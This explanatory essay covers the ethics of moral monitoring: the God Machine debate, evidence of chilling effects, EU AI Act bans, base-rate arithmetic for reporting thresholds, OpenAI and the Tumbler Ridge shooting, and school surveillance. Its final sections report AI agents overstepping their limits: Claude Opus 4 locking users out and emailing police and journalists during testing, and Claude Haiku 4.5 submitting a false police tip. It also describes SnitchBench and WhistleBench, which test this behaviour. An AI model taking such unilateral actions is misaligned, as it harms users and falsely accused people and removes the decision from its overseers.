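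Persson and Savulescu reply that a man who wants to stay in a room, and doesn't know the door is locked, stays freely. Harris cites John Locke, who held that such a man stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. Both descriptions can be true. Frankfurt's argument supports the view that people still deserve praise for their good choices, but it doesn't show that they lose nothing because of the machine.

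Harris also objected that nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion, and that no lesson is worth the torture of a child. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects to the power the God Machine would give some people over others. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere. Sparrow argues that the techniques used to stop a murder could also be used to control any other motive, so the God Machine dominates even the people it never interferes with. He contrasts this with moral education, where a teacher has to be ready to give reasons and might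 lose the argument.

He also doubts that people should be trusted to run this technology if they are too flawed to handle the ones they already have. A government with a tool that alters motives could more easily make citizens docile than make them act for the right reasons.

### Where the disagreement lies

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would take away the freedom and the ability to commit atrocities, and that it wouldn't improve anyone's motives. In their last reply, *Enharrisment* (2016), they class it with interventions that promote moral behaviour but undermine freedom. They still think it might be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

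They therefore disagree with Harris about how much the lost freedom is worth. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes their argument that the law already forbids serious crime, and that having no victims would outweigh any loss from making such crime impossible. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that critics still have to explain why moral conduct is not valuable enough to outweigh the freedom to do wrong. Harris's examples show that losing a freedom one never uses can be a real loss, but not that losing the freedom to commit serious crimes matters much. Travelling abroad is innocent, and many people think the dying should control their own deaths, whereas nobody has a right to commit murder.

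The dispute about power is harder to settle. When Harris asked who would regulate the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review it. The assembly could decide whether the machine should prevent borderline acts, but some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would always be prevented, and others would always be allowed. If members were about to change either of these permanent categories, the machine would intervene. This would stop a future tyranny from making the machine prevent peaceful protest, for example. But it would also alter the minds of elected legislators who disagreed with the machine's founders. By Pettit's standard, that makes the domination worse, since nobody could overrule the machine.

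Harris also disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about trust. He imagines a machine that reasons for itself and concludes that beauty and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, so it engineers future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who permits the torture of children may be no more reliable than the machine. Their reply casts doubt on God without giving any reason to trust the machine.

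### The case for monitoring and the case against

Real monitoring systems can help prevent harm by giving someone a chance to act in time, though they can't rewrite anyone's intentions. A school that learns of a pupil's plan to attack a classmate can speak to both families that afternoon. Monitoring can also deter people who expect to get caught. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near speed cameras, though many of the studies were weak. Monitoring can also protect victims who don't dare to complain, such as a trainee whose manager harasses her and writes her reference. The records might also clear a manager who has done nothing wrong.

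One argument against monitoring is that it invades privacy. People choose to tell a doctor, a sister and an employer different things, and someone who reads everything takes that choice away. The loss is especially serious when the records contain moral data.

Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it, and that power can outlast its original purpose. A government that buys a system to find people planning violence can usually also use it to find people planning a march. *Stop the Chill*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that US government agencies increasingly use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists.

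Another objection is that monitored people behave well out of fear. A cashier who leaves the till alone only because of the camera has learned nothing about honesty, and may steal when the camera breaks. This is close to Harris's idea that goodness requires choosing for a reason. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) argues that upbringing and education are among the few reliable ways to make people more moral. The shopkeeper can fairly reply that the money is still in the till. Fear is a poor way to improve character, but monitoring meant to prevent serious harm doesn't have to do that. The objection is therefore strongest against monitoring by schools and by employers who say they want to build an ethical culture.

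Automation makes it possible to enforce far more rules than before. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney on Schneier on Security, predicts systems that detect littering or jaywalking, link the offence to a person's official record and fine them at once. The God Machine would ignore such offences. People also have a good reason to tolerate some lawbreaking, because it can change voters' minds about a law. In many countries, gay couples broke the law for decades before most voters decided that the law was wrong. If the law had been perfectly enforced, far fewer voters would have known such a couple.

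### Evidence of chilling effects

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up or tone down lawful conduct because they fear the consequences of being observed. Rautenberg and Murray (2024), in *Making tangible the long-term harm linked to the chilling effects*, warn that it may slowly push people towards the mainstream. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people don't do.

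In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass online surveillance by the US government. Penney, then a doctoral student, realised that the leaks gave him a way to measure people's reactions in real time, as he recounts in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. His 2016 study counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views had been rising before the leaks. They then fell by roughly a quarter within two months and hadn't recovered more than a year later.

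Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period and found that people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Both studies compare behaviour before and after the leaks, so other news could explain part of the change. Neither can show why any particular person stayed away.

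Interviews can supply the reasons. Daragh Murray studies how AI-driven surveillance affects everyday behaviour and democracy, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI in surveillance*. In 2026 he published *Pushed Into the Shadows* with Pete Fussey and Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all of them targets of digital surveillance.

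Some people had stopped attending protests or using social media, and others had switched to encrypted messages or softened what they said. These changes could occur whether people were being watched or only believed they were. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*, which summarises the related report to the UN, adds that groups removed critical words from their publications and relabelled human rights work as neutral "aid". *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) describes organisations that deleted their websites and archives to protect their staff. Other organisations withdrew from social media, which made them less visible to donors.

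This evidence shows how surveillance can damage an organisation that nobody has banned. It can't show how common the damage is, because the researchers sought out people who had been targets and heard from fewer than two people per state on average. The participants had also experienced spyware, harassment and prosecution, so their reactions may be a poor guide to those of office workers whose employer scans email for bribes. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, had also used qualitative research, in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

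### When only a machine reads

Operators often defend monitoring by pointing out that no person reads a message unless the software flags it. The American judge Richard Posner made this argument about intelligence agencies in 2005. He wrote that a computer can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient, and that having computers sift the data first keeps people from reading most of it.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In a 2018 paper, he imagines leaving his diary in a café and coming back to find it on a stranger's table, unopened. He had lost control of the diary, but he thinks he had kept his privacy, because the stranger hadn't read it. By the same reasoning, a government that collects emails nobody ever reads hasn't yet invaded anyone's privacy. Macnish thinks the collection can still do harm, because it can frighten people and create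 a store of emails that someone may abuse later.

Philosophers who define privacy as control over one's information hold that a diary's owner loses privacy when a stranger has the diary, even unopened, because the owner now depends on the stranger's restraint. The diary is an imperfect comparison for an automated evaluator, because the stranger knows nothing of the contents until they open it, while the evaluator has already processed every message and can produce a verdict at any moment. A manager who receives the verdict that an employee is "probably dishonest" has learned something private without reading any of the employee's messages.

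Hardly anyone objects when a spam filter reads their email, because it only moves messages to another folder in the same account. How much monitoring software intrudes depends mainly on what it passes on, to whom, and what they can do with it. Software that sends scores to an employer intrudes a good deal, even if no human ever opens a message, while software that reads everything but can report only to the user intrudes very little.

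Persson and Savulescu note that billions of people are comfortable with a God who knows all their thoughts, and suggest that there may be no right to privacy. A simpler explanation is that people care about who knows their secrets and what the knower might do with them, and believers don't expect God to tell other people what they think.

Psychologists have found conflicting evidence on whether people mind being monitored by a machine less than being monitored by a person. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments on tracking at work. In all five, participants were more willing to accept tracking by software alone than by people. One experiment suggested that this was because participants worried less about negative judgement from software and so expected to feel freer.

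Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the opposite. In one experiment, 157 students on a video call invented themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched them. The feed was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for their park. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those with a human observer. They were also more likely to criticise the monitoring (31% against 7%).

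In that experiment, the assistant spoke to the students while the supposed AI sent text. Schlund and Zitek ran a similar experiment with 117 people in which both sent text. The gap narrowed, but people monitored by the supposed AI still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). Schlund and Zitek interpret the lower output as resistance, but participants' sense of autonomy didn't account for it, so some may have found the AI discouraging. Everyone in both experiments was monitored, so the results can't show how people would have done without monitoring.

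The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter too. In another experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed a sample of their calls. The table gives their average sense of autonomy on a seven-point scale.

| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| To give feedback for the worker's development | 3.2 | 3.0 |

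The difference between algorithmic and human tracking was significant only when the purpose was evaluation. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people accepted software in the earlier experiments because the tracking was mostly for self-improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast varied the stated purpose in one of their experiments and participants still preferred software. Participants in the two teams' studies may also have pictured different uses of the software. It is a relief when software keeps a person's data away from a critical boss, but it may not be when the software judges the person instead.

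### A test for monitoring

In *Just Surveillance?* (2014), Macnish adapts the questions that philosophers have long asked about whether a war is just. The sociologist Gary Marx had drawn up a list of 29 questions about surveillance in 1998, but five do most of the work:

- *Legitimate aim.* The operator has to name a harm that the monitoring is meant to prevent. "Stopping bribery" is specific enough to check, whereas "promoting good character" could justify watching anything.
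- *Proper authority.* Whoever orders the monitoring must be entitled to do so, and must answer to someone who can stop it.
- *Necessity.* No less intrusive measure would do the job about as well.
- *Likelihood of success.* There has to be evidence that the monitoring works against the harm in question. A 2019 review of 40 years of research found that security cameras reduced crime by about 13% overall, with the clearest results in car parks, but had no significant effect on violent crime. A city that installs them to stop stabbings would have trouble passing.
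- *Proportionality.* The harm that monitoring does must not exceed the good it achieves. The harm includes the loss of privacy for everyone monitored, any chilling effect, and the cost of false alarms to innocent people.

A system has to pass all five tests. Monitoring with an important aim is still wrong if the method doesn't work, and so is cheap, effective monitoring that nobody had the right to order. Macnish also asks whether the operator has announced the monitoring and is targeting the appropriate people.

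These questions help to explain why the God Machine is so hard to argue about. Savulescu and Persson gave it an excellent aim and defined it as infallible. The remaining questions are proportionality, on which Harris disagrees with them, and authority, on which Sparrow does.

### Applying the test to three systems

Suppose Flora buys an AI adviser that monitors her messages and stress levels and warns her before she sends something cruel. Her employer installs software that scans staff messages for harassment. Her government scans everyone's private messages for plans to commit violence. All three systems might use the same language model.

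Flora can authorise her own adviser because the privacy at stake is mostly hers and she can switch the adviser off. She doesn't need to prove that it is necessary. A poor chance of success also matters less, since she is the one who has to put up with useless warnings. But she can't consent for the friends whose messages it reads, so it should process their messages on her device and store nothing from them. The judgement would change if the developer sold her stress readings to an insurer, because someone else would then be observing her.

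The employer has a legitimate aim, but its staff can't consent as freely as Flora can, because they might lose their jobs if they refuse. The employer would have a better claim to authority if a union or an elected staff body agreed to the monitoring than if it relied on a clause in the contract, especially if that body could end the monitoring.

Necessity is harder to show. Suppose the company has 20 serious cases of harassment a year. An independent reporting line would reveal 12 of them, and scanning every message as well would raise the total to 15. Only those 3 additional cases can justify the extra intrusion. The total could also be lower, because harassers who know about the scanning may switch to their own phones or wait until they are alone with someone. The scanning would also cover what 2,000 colleagues write about their illnesses and divorces. Necessity would be easier to show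 for a narrower system, such as one that examines the messages between two people after one of them complains.

In the call-centre experiment, people accepted monitoring more readily when it was for their own development. An employer that wants this acceptance has to use the monitoring only for development, by keeping the results from anyone who decides on pay or dismissal. If it promises feedback and later uses the results to sack people, it has deceived them and given them little reason to trust it again.

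The government has the most important aim of the three, since lives may be at stake. It also has the most power, because it can imprison people and they can't leave it as they could leave a job. It therefore needs the clearest authority, which means a public law, advance approval from an independent judge and a court where people can complain. The UN report recommends prior authorisation and judicial oversight for the same reason. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that participants in the debate on the UN report also urged states to weigh each technology's harm against its usefulness in context.

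Actual practice can be far from this. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that UK intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets, almost entirely in secret, and that the law exempts them from many rules. The campaign group pieced this together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so the details are uncertain. The secrecy also makes the test hard for outsiders to apply, because they can't judge necessity or success without knowing what the system does.

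Some secrecy is reasonable, since police can't warn a suspect that they are listening. A government can still publish the rules, the number of people it monitors and the results of independent inspections without naming anyone.

Scanning a whole population is unnecessary whenever the police could instead get a warrant to monitor particular suspects. A defender of mass scanning can reply that police need it to find suspects before they can apply for a warrant. This is a serious argument, but scanning would subject the whole population to monitoring in order to catch a very small number of plotters, who have the strongest motive to use another app. Evidence about chilling effects suggests that many of those who changed their behaviour would be people with lawful business, such as journalists and protest organisers. Targeted monitoring under a warrant can be justified, but scanning everyone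 would need much better evidence of success than governments usually publish.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union bans some uses of AI outright instead of letting the operator judge whether they are justified. The bans, in Article 5 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

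The ban on *social scoring* covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as governments. But a score is illegal only if it leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. A town that moved a family down the housing queue because of parking fines and rude comments online would probably break the rule on both counts. The Act isn't meant to stop lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, so a bank can still score customers on their record of repaying loans.

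A second ban prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep. According to the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, employers can't use the exception for general monitoring of staff stress. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect promotion. This is similar to the distinction between development and evaluation that Schlund and Zitek tested.

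The Commission also interprets the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. Under this reading, the ban prohibits an employer from using a webcam to detect anger in its staff, but not from judging their mood from the wording of their emails. This gap is large because language models can now infer so much from text, although data protection and employment law still apply.

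Article 5 even forbids something like a crude God Machine. Nobody may use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a particular person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

These bans don't apply to systems that states use only for national security, defence or military purposes. The UN report recommends strictly prohibiting social scoring, predictive policing and mass surveillance everywhere, but it doesn't bind governments.

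## Setting the threshold for reporting or punishing someone

Even when monitoring is lawful and justified, somebody has to decide how sure to be of a verdict before banning a person, suspending them from school or calling the police. That level of certainty is the *threshold*. Lowering it catches more dangerous people but also gets more innocent people into trouble. If the danger is rare, most alarms will be false even when the evaluator is very accurate, so anyone setting a threshold should first estimate how many false alarms it would produce.

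### Rare dangers and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a company screens the messages of 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning violence. The *base rate*, or how common the target behavior is among everyone screened, is 1 in 100,000. The screen flags 90% of the people planning violence and 0.1% of everyone else.

The screen therefore flags 90 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000. These are *false alarms*, flags on people who have done nothing wrong and don't intend to. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged people (90 out of about 10,090) are planning anything, even though the screen is right about 99.9% of innocent people. It is easy to mistake the 0.1% for the share of flags that are wrong, which is over 99%.

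Reviewers then read the flagged messages. If they keep 90% of the true flags and clear 99% of the false ones, 81 planners and 100 innocent people remain. The company reports all 181 to the police, and 45% of them are planning violence. It misses 19 planners, because the screen didn't flag 10 and the reviewers cleared 9.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a given person is planning violence are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%), which brings them to about 1 to 111. A reviewer's agreement multiplies them by another 90 (90% divided by 1%), which brings them to about 81 to 100. Both steps provide strong evidence, but the base rate is tiny.

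The same screen would raise far fewer false alarms if the company applied it only to people about whom somebody had already complained. If 100 out of 10,000 such people were planning violence, it would still flag 90 of them but only about 10 innocent people, so nine in ten flags would be correct before any human review. This is a strong practical argument for targeted monitoring, although such monitoring would miss planners whom nobody has complained about.

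The figures for the reviewers' accuracy are optimistic. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, but a chapter of a realistic thriller might fool both. Reviewers are also looking for something rare, which people tend to miss. If they cleared only 95% of the false flags, the company would report 500 innocent people along with the 81 planners.

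### Moving the threshold

Most screens give each person a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be for that person to be flagged. The table compares three thresholds, again with invented rates and on the assumption that the reviewers are equally accurate at each.

| Setting | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Planners missed |
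|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 70% of planners, 0.01% of others) | 70 | 1,000 | 63 | 10 | 37 |
| Middle (90%, 0.1%) | 90 | 10,000 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| Loose (98%, 1%) | 98 | 100,000 | 88 | 1,000 | 12 |

The middle setting catches 18 more planners than the strict one, but it also reports 90 more innocent people to the police, or 5 for each extra planner caught. The loose setting catches only about 7 more planners than the middle one and reports roughly 125 more innocent people for each of them.

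The loose setting is probably worse than it looks. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers need about 1,700 hours for the middle setting and 17,000 for the loose one. Unless the company hires ten times as many reviewers, they will have less time for each case and make more mistakes.

Choosing between these settings takes more than arithmetic, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is dangerous, *B* the good that a correct report does, and *C* the harm that a mistaken one does. On average, reporting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a correct report does 19 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should report anyone whose probability is above 5%. If the good and harm are equal, the threshold should be 50%.

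*B* is smaller than the harm of a shooting, because the police may be unable to prevent it. *C* is larger than the harm of an unwelcome police visit, since some innocent people will face arrest or a forced psychiatric examination, and others who hear about it may stop confiding in a chatbot that might have calmed them down. Ignoring these differences would make the formula seem to justify reporting almost everybody, because a shooting is so much worse than a visit. *B* and *C* also change with the threshold. Police who receive a thousand false reports will pay less attention to the next one, which lowers the value of every correct report.

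### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, whose conversations involved gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. He wrote that OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

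About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada ‘disappointed’ as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols*. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports a more serious allegation from the people suing OpenAI. They claim that two of the staff who read the conversations thought there was a credible risk that Van Rootselaar would seriously injure someone, and urged the company to alert Canadian authorities. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

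Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after her identity became public the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police to the banned account.

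O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI can now judge that someone poses an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

Work on the new criteria had started "several months" before her letter, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. Apparently nobody applied them to the old case in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck messages it had flagged over the previous year, and Altman told him this was already under way, according to The Logic. Any organisation that lowers its threshold should recheck its old cases without being asked, because they probably include people it would now report.

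OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current procedure. Automated tools flag conversations that show signs of trouble, and trained staff assess each one along with the messages around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

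The attack came about eight months after the flag, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. Requiring an imminent risk makes sense for an emergency call that sends police to a house the same night, but not for an early warning that might let a doctor or a firearms officer look into someone's situation over several weeks. OpenAI has loosened what counts as evidence of an imminent risk, but its policy still requires the risk to be imminent.

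### The lawsuits

Seven families of victims were the first to sue OpenAI. In September, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that another 30 claims were coming from people including school staff and students. The provincial government sued later that month, and by November there were 41 lawsuits. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police.

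OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said the witnesses and records were there and the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. In November, OpenAI added that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

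Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

The comparison with therapy supports both sides. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, so a threat made in therapy is much better evidence than a flag from a system that screens hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI had more than a flag, because its staff had read the conversations and picked out this account. That put the company closer to a therapist's position than to a phone company's.

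The cases also concern what ChatGPT told the shooter. On 3 December, a California judge ordered OpenAI to release the chat logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI might therefore be held responsible for its chatbot's replies even if it had no duty to call the police.

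### Judging the decision without hindsight

Canadian politicians thought OpenAI had done far too little. Solomon said internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the timeline "infuriating". Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports Solomon's view that Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs promptly. Part of this criticism is hard to answer. OpenAI considered the account dangerous enough to ban, but the ban protected only OpenAI's service and made nobody in Tumbler Ridge safer.

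In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against making AI companies liable for what they don't report, because he thinks it would encourage more corporate surveillance and expose users to police investigations over private conversations. The same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would judge OpenAI by its process and whether it followed that process, and would require companies to publish their criteria for reporting people and how many they report.

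To judge the June decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked similar at the time, because after a shooting everything in the shooter's account looks like a warning. If there were 400 such accounts, including hers, and only she went on to kill, a rule strict enough to catch her would have sent 399 other people's names to the police. By the formula above, that is worthwhile only if a correct report does more than 399 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. It might if the police handle most reports with a quiet conversation, but almost certainly wouldn't if they send armed officers. Only OpenAI could find out how many accounts looked similar, and it hasn't published the number.

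It was foreseeable in 2025 that people would rarely tell a chatbot the target, means and timing of a crime, so criteria that relied on those details would miss real plans. It was also foreseeable that a banned user would open another account. If the plaintiffs prove that two reviewers recommended calling the police, it is fair to ask who overruled them and why, whatever happened afterwards.

Hindsight can also make OpenAI look better. The company already knew what had happened when it said that its new criteria would have caught this account, so the statement is weak evidence that the criteria will catch the next such account.

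Geist's emphasis on process is sensible but incomplete, because a company can follow a badly chosen threshold exactly. Outsiders also need figures so that they can judge the threshold itself.

### What OpenAI's reports to the police have led to

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI announced the figure in October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals in three months is about one per million users or fewer. That suggests a high threshold, but without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is too high.

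Details of two of the cases are public. In the first, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. Deputies visited the woman and found she had kept screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

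The other case is in Brazil, where a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent.

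The Florida report is much easier to defend, because the police found evidence that didn't come from ChatGPT. The farmer's case is unresolved, and 54 days in custody would be a serious harm if he was detained by mistake. In both cases, investigators apparently received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show that the user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. A company that reports someone should send enough of the conversation, from both sides, for the police to understand it.

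### False alarms in schools

Schools were using automated screening before chatbot companies began reporting users, and some have counted the false alarms. In 2023, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced software from the company Gaggle that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. The software sent the district more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

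So officials thought only a little over a third of the alerts, roughly 400, were worth attention. That is far better than the 1 in 100 in the hypothetical screen, mainly because distress and bullying are much more common among teenagers than plans for violence. The share of alerts that prevented harm may be smaller, since an alert can be worth a conversation even if no one was in danger. The count also leaves out students in trouble whom Gaggle never flagged, so it can't show what share of real problems the software finds.

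Gaggle's supporters could reply that 800 wasted checks are justified if even one of the other 400 saved a life. The company has claimed that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that Gaggle designed its own measure for that figure and keeps the workings of its software secret. Even an independent researcher would find it very hard to count the lives saved, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the alerts.

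The harm from a false alarm depends on what adults do next. If a teacher reads a flagged essay and moves on, the teacher loses a minute. At the other extreme, Florida allows officials to send a child for an involuntary psychiatric examination, and a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

False alarms also affect some people more than others. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says public records show that monitoring software has flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet* and material about Martin Luther King Jr. It adds that monitoring has exposed private details about students' sexuality. Even a correct alert creates a sensitive record that somebody has to protect. Newsday reports that journalists who requested public records about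 school surveillance accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, stored without a password.

Students in Lawrence have sued the school district, alleging that it searches everyone's work without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. The district stopped using Gaggle but installed different monitoring software without a school board vote, according to the newspaper's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The new product may well raise fewer false alarms, but parents can't know that unless the district keeps counting them.

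### Whether an AI system should report people itself

At OpenAI, software flags conversations and staff decide whether to call the police. An AI agent, a language model that can act on its own, for example by sending emails or running programs, could contact the police without staff making that decision. While testing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model tools for taking such actions, showed it apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and told it to take the initiative. The model often took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of their systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

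Other researchers have since built tests for this behaviour, and *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two of them. SnitchBench measures how often agents contact the authorities or the media when they find evidence of great harm. WhistleBench does this too, but also varies the instructions, the moral framing and the available tools. A high score on such a test shows that a model is willing to report people, but not that it can tell the guilty from the innocent. Testing that would require scenarios where the evidence looks damning but has an innocent explanation.

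There is a case for letting agents report wrongdoing. An agent that analyses a drug trial may be the only one to notice that somebody has invented the results, and patients could die if it does nothing. Most people would admire an employee who took the same evidence to the regulator.

An employee usually knows things that an AI agent doesn't. She can ask a colleague whether the odd figures belong to a training exercise, and she will remember that the finance director and the auditor fell out last year, while an agent may have only the files. Anyone who knows that an agent might call the police could also plant a forged memo for it to find and get a rival investigated. Agents also handle many innocent files, so even a low error rate can produce many false reports. If they handle 50 million ordinary work files and misread one in 100,000 as evidence of a crime, they will send 500 false reports.

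Developers have mostly ruled out AI models reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle if the misconduct is severe and other options have failed. For now, though, it tells Claude to basically rule it out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. A late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality.

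These rules apply only to the models, so staff can still report users. In a blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic's staff reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

An agent can also send a false report without having judged anybody. In July 2026, while Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 on real websites, the model used a form on a Philadelphia police site to submit a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Developers should therefore block agents' access to police forms and emergency lines unless a task needs it, however good the model's ethics are.

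An agent that finds apparent fraud can respond without contacting outsiders. It can tell the user, refuse to continue, or alert a compliance officer if the organisation has set up a channel for that. The compliance officer can then check the facts before anyone's reputation suffers. This arrangement fails when the compliance officer is part of the fraud, which is when a human whistleblower would go outside the organisation. Current rules still keep the agent from doing so, at the risk that some fraud goes unreported. Better evidence could change this trade-off, especially a measurement of how often agents make false reports in cases that resemble real work.

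### Responses short of calling the police

A company has options between calling the police and doing nothing, and the formula for the threshold applies to each response separately. A response that does little harm when it is mistaken needs much less certainty. Showing a crisis line to a novelist who is writing a murder scene wastes a few seconds, so a chatbot can show one on slight evidence.

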